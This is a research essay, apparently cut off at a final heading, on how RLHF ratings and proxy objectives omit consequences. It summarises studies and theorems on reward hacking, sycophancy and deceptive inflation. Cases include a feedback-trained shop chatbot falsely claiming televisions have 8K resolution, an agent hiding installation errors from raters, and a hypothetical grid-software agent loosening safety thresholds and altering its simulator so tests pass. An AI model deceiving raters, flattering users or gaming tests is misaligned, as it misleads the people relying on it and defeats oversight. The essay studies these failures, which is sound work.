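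The large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store whose service it preferred. Under immediate feedback, it made this choice straight after the conversations. Under *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement, and under *oracle hindsight*, it received the full information. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 further scenarios for testing. They also compared the simulated customer with people in ten scenarios. Its preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

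They then trained smaller models on the comparisons using either PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, or DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the preferred answers. The table gives the shop results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
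| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose and true utility fell as the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. By the end of PPO training, the average customer would have been better off leaving the shop. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. In one conversation, this chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the three televisions had it. Customers were less satisfied with that kind of answer, so a developer who compared the two chatbots by satisfaction would have picked the wrong one. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and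 course advice.

The researchers also recruited 200 people to shop with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the service before buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterward. Buyers could also return the item, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
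|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary preference dataset would contain only the ratings in the first row, which hardly distinguish the two chatbots. The purchases were pretend and the result came within minutes, so the study is weak evidence about harms that take months to appear. It does show that people can miss a large difference in how well advice serves them when they first judge it.

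### What simulated hindsight leaves out

With partial hindsight, the customer learns one fact about one purchase, which was not enough in a case Liang and colleagues describe. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the options had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only one that qualified. The racks did adjust, so the result gave the customer no reason to complain. Under the researchers' rule, the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. Oracle hindsight could reveal this loss, because the other dishwasher's price is in the table.

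An effect outside the table is harder to deal with. Suppose some televisions use twice as much electricity as others. The table has no column for electricity, so the simulator never produces an electricity bill, and the true-utility score leaves it out too. A chatbot could score perfectly on every measure in the experiment while recommending the most wasteful television. Adding the bill to the simulation would help only if the evaluator cared about it. An evaluator who cared but saw no bill would have to guess the cost, and so would again be judging by foresight.

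The invented hospital could easily make this mistake by building a simulator from its own records. The simulator would show raters fewer harms after early discharge and no deaths at home, so they would sensibly prefer the advice to leave early. In world A this is the wrong choice, and they would make it confidently because they would believe they had seen the results.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to mislead, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. If a simulator wrongly labels one television in ten as faulty, the chatbot can't lower that rate by praising the televisions. The researchers tested this by replacing the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the chatbot. Under PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 that immediate feedback produced.

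The argument is convincing about lying, provided the simulator doesn't read the conversation. If it did, the chatbot could mislead it too. But the argument does not show that the chatbot's advice will be good. Suppose the simulator always predicts that cheap dishwashers will last for years. The chatbot gains nothing by lying about them, but it gains by steering customers towards them, because w overrates that purchase even when the conversation is honest. A missing effect is the same kind of error, because it consistently makes choices look better than they are when the simulator leaves out their harm.

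Users sometimes approve of an answer even after it has misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model flagged conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion. Users approved of these conversations more often than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values, but this result is partly circular because expressions of regret helped identify those cases. Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, which suggests they had not noticed that the beliefs were false.

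Hindsight feedback therefore also requires the rater to recognise the consequence. Sharma and colleagues also point out that someone who regrets sending a message Claude drafted may never return to the conversation to say so.

They also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had learned the users' preference. On 360 invented prompts, they used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The share of flagged answers changed little, which suggests that the reward model had not simply copied the users' preference but also did not reliably select against such answers.

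### Work that the rater never sees

An assistant that searches the web, runs commands or edits files does much of its work where the rater can't see it. The rater's label then reflects an opinion of the visible part and assumptions about the rest, but not what actually happened in the hidden part.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapted the usual model of preferences to this situation. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let o be what the rater sees of it. The rater considers various sequences that could have produced o and gives each a probability B(s | o). The work then appears to be worth

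Ĝ(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s),

and the rater prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′))), where β measures how reliably the rater picks whichever looks better. Ordinary RLHF, which assumes that raters see everything, ends up training the system to maximise Ĝ instead of G.

In the main example, an agent has to install a piece of software and can set its command to discard error messages. If the log shows no installation, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that success is worth 6, not trying 0, a failure with a visible error −4 and a hidden failure −5. The installation works half the time. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so the log appears to be worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

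| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide errors. Hiding them stops improving its ratings only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 80%, because the rater then judges an empty log to be worse than an error message.

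In a second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, and some raters assume the agent skipped the job. The agent can then get better ratings by printing a long log that the raters would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call it *overjustification* when an agent accepts a worse result to stop raters underestimating its work. Hiding errors is *deceptive inflation*, which makes raters overestimate what the agent did. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the behaviour RLHF favours differs from the behaviour that is best under the true objective, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

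A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could sometimes correct for part of this. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the rater's choices can reveal only an average of the values of those two outcomes. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs in four small simulations. The corrected version found the best behaviour in three of the four, though they attributed one of these successes to luck, while ordinary RLHF never found it.

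They also cite later experiments in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had a partial view or little time. The shopping study is further evidence, even though Liang and colleagues present it as a study of delay. Their customers could not see the table of features, which would have exposed the false claim about 8K resolution at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the delay and how much from the missing view. For long logs, it might be enough to have raters inspect everything in a few cases and combine those ratings with many cheaper ones, an approach that Lang and colleagues mention.

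### Costs to people nobody asks

People who use a chatbot usually rate it on their own behalf. The label records what an answer is worth to them, including other people's interests only as far as the rater knows and cares about them. Suppose going home today is worth 2 more to a patient than staying until Friday, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, but leaves his daughter worse off by 5. If he thinks only of himself, he will choose the advice to leave σ(2), or 88%, of the time, although leaving makes the two of them worse off by 3 overall. Hindsight wouldn't change this, because he may already know exactly what she will lose.

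The best evidence concerns *sycophancy*, the excessive agreement and flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would consider them at fault, and read advice that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

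Participants rated the flattering advice about 9–15% higher in quality, but it left them 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

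Training a model on these ratings would favour the advice that served the other person worse. But Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on them, and they measured participants' intentions, not how the other person fared. They also had no neutral advice for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the benefits of criticism.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how one person's label on one question affects overall welfare when a developer pools everyone's labels to train a single model. The effect is the gap between that person's chance of choosing an answer and the chance the trained model predicts, multiplied by how much welfare depends on that question once people are using the model. Pooling therefore does damage where the data systematically misrepresent people's preferences on questions that matter to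 society. The data would do this, for example, if they left out everyone who is harmed. The formula assumes that the training questions cover every relevant feature.

There is little evidence on this gap. Cheng and colleagues studied effects on other people but did no training, while Liang and colleagues trained chatbots but measured only what happened to the buyer. It is reasonable to expect that training on users' ratings can shift harm onto other people, but neither study shows how often this happens or how severe the harm is.

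### Ratings that change when the answer does not

All of these gaps can occur even when raters have definite opinions, but some ratings may not reflect a definite opinion at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from something survey researchers have known since the 1960s, which is that people will answer questions they have no settled view on, and may answer differently a few months later.

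Some raters in PRISM scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. In 20% of 683 pairs of these repeated ratings, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello" on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, 29% of the repeated ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points. One rater scored a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

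These inconsistencies may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

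*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps. One praised the accuracy of an explanation of the name "morning star" moments after choosing the other answer.

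The experiment shows that many raters have a weak grasp of what they chose and why. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the answers were swapped after raters chose, and an ordinary dataset would have kept the original label. The written reasons still fitted the answer the person had chosen in about a third of the swaps, and clearly fitted the substitute in only 21%.

Wu also reversed some of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. On the usual accuracy test, reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, although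 the chosen answers' scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

Unreliable labels and missing consequences are separate faults, and correcting one can leave the other in place. Suppose raters who know nothing about deaths at home would choose the advice to leave today 80% of the time, but a quarter of their labels flip at random. The recorded share falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. A developer may conclude that the raters were careless, and clearer instructions or repeated ratings could bring the share back to 80%. The labels would then be reliable, but they would still not account for the deaths, and they would favor the advice to leave today more strongly than before.

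Cleaning the data can also remove the only sign of the problem. If one rater in twenty is a nurse who knows about the deaths and always chooses Friday, a majority vote on each pair will usually discard the nurse's label. A developer who expects some random disagreement has no reason to look into the discarded label. Checking each rater for consistency would flag neither the nurse nor most of the others. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, such checks cannot detect people who interpret the question differently but consistently. A rater who always judges discharge advice by how reassuring it sounds would pass.

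## What optimisation does to an effect the objective omits

A hospital can use a model of recorded readmissions to plan how many beds it will need next month. The model leaves out patients who die at home, but this doesn't matter for planning because they don't take up a bed. If the hospital uses the model to choose when to discharge patients, the same omission can lead to deaths. Minimising recorded harms leads to early discharge, even in world A, where early discharge does more harm overall.

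### From predicting to choosing

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a score that looks accurate until a system uses it to select answers. A language model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a feature unrelated to quality.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
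|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score has a 0.88 correlation with acceptability over the answers the model normally gives, so a developer who checked the score on a random sample would probably be satisfied. But a system that picks the highest-scoring answer always gives answer 3, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

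RLHF usually stops short of this because developers penalise the model for moving far from where it started. The new probability of an answer z is then proportional to

π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ),

where π₀(z) is its original probability, r(z) is its score, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 0.04, average acceptability rises to 0.86, because training mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1. At λ = 0.01 it is down to 0.78, and at λ = 0.005 it is 0.55, well below where it began.

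Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describe an *error-regret mismatch*, in which a reward model has a low error on its data but a system trained on it falls far short of the best it could have done. This happens mainly because training moves the system towards behaviour that was rare in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a good result. That guarantee is of little use when the data omit an effect, because it depends on error relative to the true reward, and the developer can measure only error relative to the record.

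A system that values only one outcome wrongly may still choose that outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. Suppose a system values three of the settings exactly as people do but gives the crash the highest value. It agrees with people on 75% of the settings and chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single error of this kind would still decide the outcome. Cross and colleagues show that such a system could pass a test of average agreement, but they do not show that training is likely to produce one.

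The harm from strong selection depends partly on how often the score is far off. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes earlier work on the gap between a score and the goal it stands for. As very large gaps become more common relative to very good outcomes, the highest scores increasingly reflect the gap. Further selection then becomes useless, and in the worst cases it lowers the average outcome. When the score omits an effect, large gaps can arise without chance, because a system can often raise its score by sacrificing what the score leaves out.

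### A model of uncounted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list s = (s₁, …, s_L) of L attributes that people value. The true value U(s) rises with every attribute. The system's objective is a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. A cost function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Resources are therefore limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ. The system moves the world from one possible state to another so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if there is none.

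Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state s\*, every uncounted attribute is at its lower bound there.

To prove it, suppose that some uncounted attribute k is still above its lower bound at s\*. The system can reduce it by a small amount ε. The proxy stays the same, since it ignores k, while the cost falls:

C(s\* − εeₖ) < C(s\*) ≤ 0,

where eₖ stands for one unit of attribute k and nothing else. Because C has no sudden jumps, the system can use the saving to add a small amount δ of some counted attribute j. The resulting state, s\* − εeₖ + δeⱼ, is possible and has a higher proxy value than s\*. The system therefore had not finished optimising at s\*, which contradicts the assumption that it settled there.

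The argument does not depend on how much people value k. Even if they valued it a thousand times as much as j, the system would still trade it away.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers count only revenue and engagement quality, although the true value is the sum of all four attributes. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space.

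Suppose the lower bounds are zero and the service starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where the squares add up to 90. The table shows one possible path, on which the two counted attributes stay equal to each other and so do the two uncounted ones.

| Stage | Each counted attribute | Each uncounted attribute | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
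| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late in the process | 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true total at first rises with the proxy, reaching its maximum of 20. It drops below its starting value once the uncounted attributes fall below about 2.3. The proxy is then at 13.4, and as it gains its last 0.8, the true total falls by another 3.9. The model also allows a system to cut diversity and well-being first, in which case the true total would fall from the beginning.

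### When the loss is certain

The first theorem determines where the uncounted attributes end up, but they need not end up worse than they began. Starting from (3, 3, 3, 3), the same optimisation ends at the same point and raises the true total from 12 to 14.14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem guarantees a loss if, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u is *compact*. Here, that means the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. A state far enough out in any direction is therefore either impossible or worth less than u. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or uses more resources than the one before.

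If the condition holds and the lower bound of an uncounted attribute is low enough, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually brings the true value down to u or lower, however low u is.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth (2026), shows how much that proviso matters. Its example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with a true value of x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness drives beauty to its lower bound. If the bound is 0, the final total is about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3) but a gain for one that started at (2, 2). If the bound is −10, the total falls to about −5.7, and if it is −100, to about −95.7. Unlimited loss is therefore guaranteed only where the omitted attribute can become extremely bad. The recommendation example can't show this because the square of a negative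 number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value with a floor, even though optimising a proxy can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, requires that some uncounted attribute be above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, this means that fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing.

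The recommendation service meets this condition when it starts at (3, 3, 6, 6). If well-being falls to zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, at 5.77 each, which is below the starting total of 18. The service does not meet the condition when it starts at (3, 3, 3, 3). Actual Balance seems more useful in practice, though applying it requires some idea of how much the uncounted attribute matters. Neither theorem indicates how soon the harm begins.

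A proxy that counts every attribute can also fail. Cross and colleagues study systems that value everything people value but trade one thing against another at the wrong rates. They prove that for every state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads to that state, however little people like it. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

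This matters for preference data, because labels that barely register an effect may give it a small weight instead of none. Suppose the recommendation service counts diversity and well-being at a tenth of their proper weight. It ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a true total of 15.5, below the starting 18. But it would end above 18 if it counted them at anything above about 0.35 of their proper weight, so a rough weight can be enough to avoid a loss.

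### Three relations between an effect and a target

The first theorem depends on the system gaining something when it gives up an uncounted attribute. Showing diverse content takes up screen space that the service could use for whatever earns the most revenue. A nurse who spends time talking to a patient's family has less time for tasks that appear in the hospital's records. An omitted good that competes for resources tends to shrink under optimisation, even if nobody wants less of it.

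A planner who adds weapons to increase blast damage also causes more fire, but burning more of the city does not help the planner knock down more buildings. Treating "buildings that do not burn" as an uncounted good does not bring fire under the theorem, because the planner has no reason to burn the remaining buildings once the last one on the target list has collapsed. This good can therefore remain well above its lower bound.

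For an omitted harm that grows with the target, the result depends on how fast it grows. Suppose a delivery company counts the value of its deliveries, x, and ignores exhaust fumes that do harm worth βx. The true value is

x − βx = (1 − β)x.

If β = 0.5, every extra delivery still does some good, though only half as much as the company thinks. If β = 1.5, every delivery, including the first, makes things worse. If the harm instead accelerates, say as x²/20, the true value peaks at x = 10 and returns to zero at x = 20. We can't tell these cases apart from the theorem alone, so someone has to measure the harm, at least roughly.

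Whether the side effect counts as a harm also depends on the aim. Fire was a bonus to planners who only wanted their targets destroyed, but a large harm to anyone who cared about the number of deaths.

The third possibility is that the system's actions don't change the omitted effect. If influenza kills the same number of discharged patients whichever day they leave, omitting those deaths doesn't affect which policy ranks higher.

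Whether an omission is harmless depends on which actions the system can take. A system that chooses discharge dates has no influence on how many patients receive a flu vaccine. If the hospital later lets the same system allocate nurses' time, vaccination will compete with the tasks that count towards its objective. The omission could then lead to deaths, even though neither the record nor the objective has changed.

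### When an omission reverses a ranking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and the true reward *hackable* if they ever rank two courses of action in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking.

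Now let the uncounted kitchen be worth k, and suppose the robot can clean any set of rooms. Take two sets with n₁ and n₂ counted rooms, where n₁ is larger, so that the first set has the higher score. The second set can be worth more only if it includes the kitchen and the first does not. It is then worth more if

n₂ + k > n₁, that is, if k > n₁ − n₂.

Since n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, if they differ, they differ by at least 1. A reversal therefore occurs exactly when k exceeds 1. If k = 1.5, for example, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less. If k = 1, the two are worth the same. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an omission is safe if everything omitted together matters less than any single thing counted.

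A reversed ranking doesn't always lead to a loss, but it does when the omitted room competes for the robot's time. A robot with time for every room gets the highest score by cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and cleaning the kitchen too doesn't lower that score. If it has time for only two rooms and k = 1.5, it cleans the attic and the bedroom, worth 2, when the kitchen and one other room would have been worth 2.5.

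The threshold of 1 also depends on the robot's plans being all or nothing. A robot that has a 10% chance of cleaning the attic and otherwise does nothing has an average score of 0.1, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a score of 0. But the second is worth more whenever k is above 0.1. For any k above zero, the same reversal occurs if the chance of cleaning the attic is small enough.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, the proxy and the true reward will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The only exceptions are when the two rank every policy identically or when one treats all policies as equally good. This result does not need Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions about resources and diminishing returns, but it shows only that such a pair exists, not that optimisation will lead to the worse of the two.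 In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Workers paid for what an employer can measure

Economists had studied a similar problem with human workers long before. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would concentrate on the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

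Holmstrom and Milgrom work out when the opponents are right. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, which the test measures, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking, which it does not. Let C₁₂ be how much extra effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly to the teacher, and C₂₂ how quickly effort on higher-order thinking becomes costly by itself. If the test measured effort on basic skills without error, the best rate of bonus would be

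B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, half what it would be if only basic skills mattered. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills (B₂ = 2), the best rate is zero. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises above 1. Rewarding the measured task therefore does harm only when it draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

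They also consider a building contractor who can move effort freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and attention to detail, which the customer can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus, because any bonus for speed, however small, would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find signs of this reasoning in fast food. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, so their income depends heavily on sales. Managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. One explanation is that a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. A franchisee who neglected it would bear the loss.

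The comparison with machines has limits. A fixed wage works in this model because people will do some work without a bonus and follow instructions about how to divide it. A system that learns from rewards alone would learn nothing from a reward that never varied. A language model is somewhere in between, since it learns much useful behaviour from text before anyone rewards it. The effect of an omission can also be more extreme in a machine. A teacher who enjoys encouraging curiosity may keep doing so despite a bonus for test scores. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, only the proxy guides the system, so nothing keeps an uncounted attribute above its minimum.

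### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse the problem in terms of how much information an objective contains. A designer gives an agent a fixed objective r̂, an imperfect version of the true reward r\*. The objective is *consequentialist*, which means it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The agent is highly capable, in that it knows how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

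Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result whose value is below a threshold V†, which lies between two benchmarks. The first is the value of acting with no information about either the world or what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want and rearranges the world to suit it. They have in mind cases where the second value is close to zero and the first is well above it.

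Their main theorem is that an objective can keep the expected result at or above the threshold only if it contains at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the second benchmark plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, in this case V† and v. For any one outcome, a capable agent has some chance of bringing it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, and p is the highest such chance.

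The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each is reachable with probability p, the designer needs to list about 1/p of them before the agent can expect to find one it can reach.

With invented values of V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 4 million bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far greater. They estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are only illustrations, so it remains unclear how much information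 a safe objective needs in practice.

In their example of a failure, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises, and the objective does not count that risk. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every possible trick in advance.

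This theorem holds even if the omitted effect does not compete for resources. An objective might include every effect and still contain too little information about how to weigh them. The danger also comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a change to the grid's software accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

The main theorem assumes, however, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. But human values are related across outcomes, and a reward model built on a language model can apply what it learns about one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward and p is the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that p could remain tiny, because similar outcomes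 tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This argument is less convincing for broad clusters. If people judged outcomes mainly by simple features that a competent agent can nearly always secure, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, suggest updating it while the agent works, and leave open whether their conclusions apply to systems that stop learning once deployed.

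Limiting the agent's capabilities is another way to avoid catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very small amount of information can produce a useful objective if the agent optimises it gently enough, provided that some of the best uninformed policies have better outcomes than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the score can keep rising while acceptability falls. In the example with three answers, strengthening the optimisation from λ = 0.04 to λ = 0.005 raises the average score from 0.617 to 0.634 but lowers average acceptability from 0.86 to 0.55.

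## How evaluations repeat the omissions of training

An evaluation can reveal a harm only if its result depends on that harm. Suppose the hospital trains its discharge chatbot on patients' ratings, then asks other patients to compare the new version with the old one. If they prefer the new version, the hospital learns that patients who didn't supply the training data like it too, but it learns nothing about deaths at home, because the second group knows no more about those deaths than the first.

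### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a passed test should change a developer's mind. For a harmful tendency H,

odds of H after a pass = odds of H before × P(pass | H) / P(pass | no H).

If models with the tendency pass as often as models without it, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds that a model has the tendency. Passing twenty more tests of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

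The fraction can also be above 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate model in ten flatters its users too much, so the odds of excessive flattery are 1 to 9. Those candidates win a preference test 80% of the time, and the others win 50% of the time. A win is then slight evidence of the harm, because it multiplies the odds by 1.6 and raises the probability of excessive flattery from 10% to about 15%.

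Preference tests can miss a benefit in the same way. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses with and without "safety summaries", part of its work on risks that become clear only over time. Users had no meaningful preference between the two in everyday chats. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday responses worse, but a company that chose features by preference alone would have had no reason to keep them.

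Sometimes a single test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source software projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so a model that solves the problem another way may fail. Someone who examines the test closely can find this fault and rewrite the test.

A set of tests may instead omit an effect entirely. A developer could have excellent tests of mathematics, programming and refusals but none of flattery. To find this gap, the developer has to start from a list of effects and look for a test of each, because there is nothing wrong with any of the individual tests.

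### A review of 445 benchmarks

Researchers who build benchmarks, or public tests of language models, often pay little attention to either problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines benchmarks' *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. This includes content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured.

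The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and coded 445 articles, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching with an expected answer, while 13% used human ratings. Exact matching works well for arithmetic, but it doesn't score any other quality of an answer.

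These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only existing benchmarks, so it can't count effects that have no benchmark. But Bean and colleagues do ask designers in their checklist to acknowledge any aspect they exclude, which would make some of these gaps easier to find.

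### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

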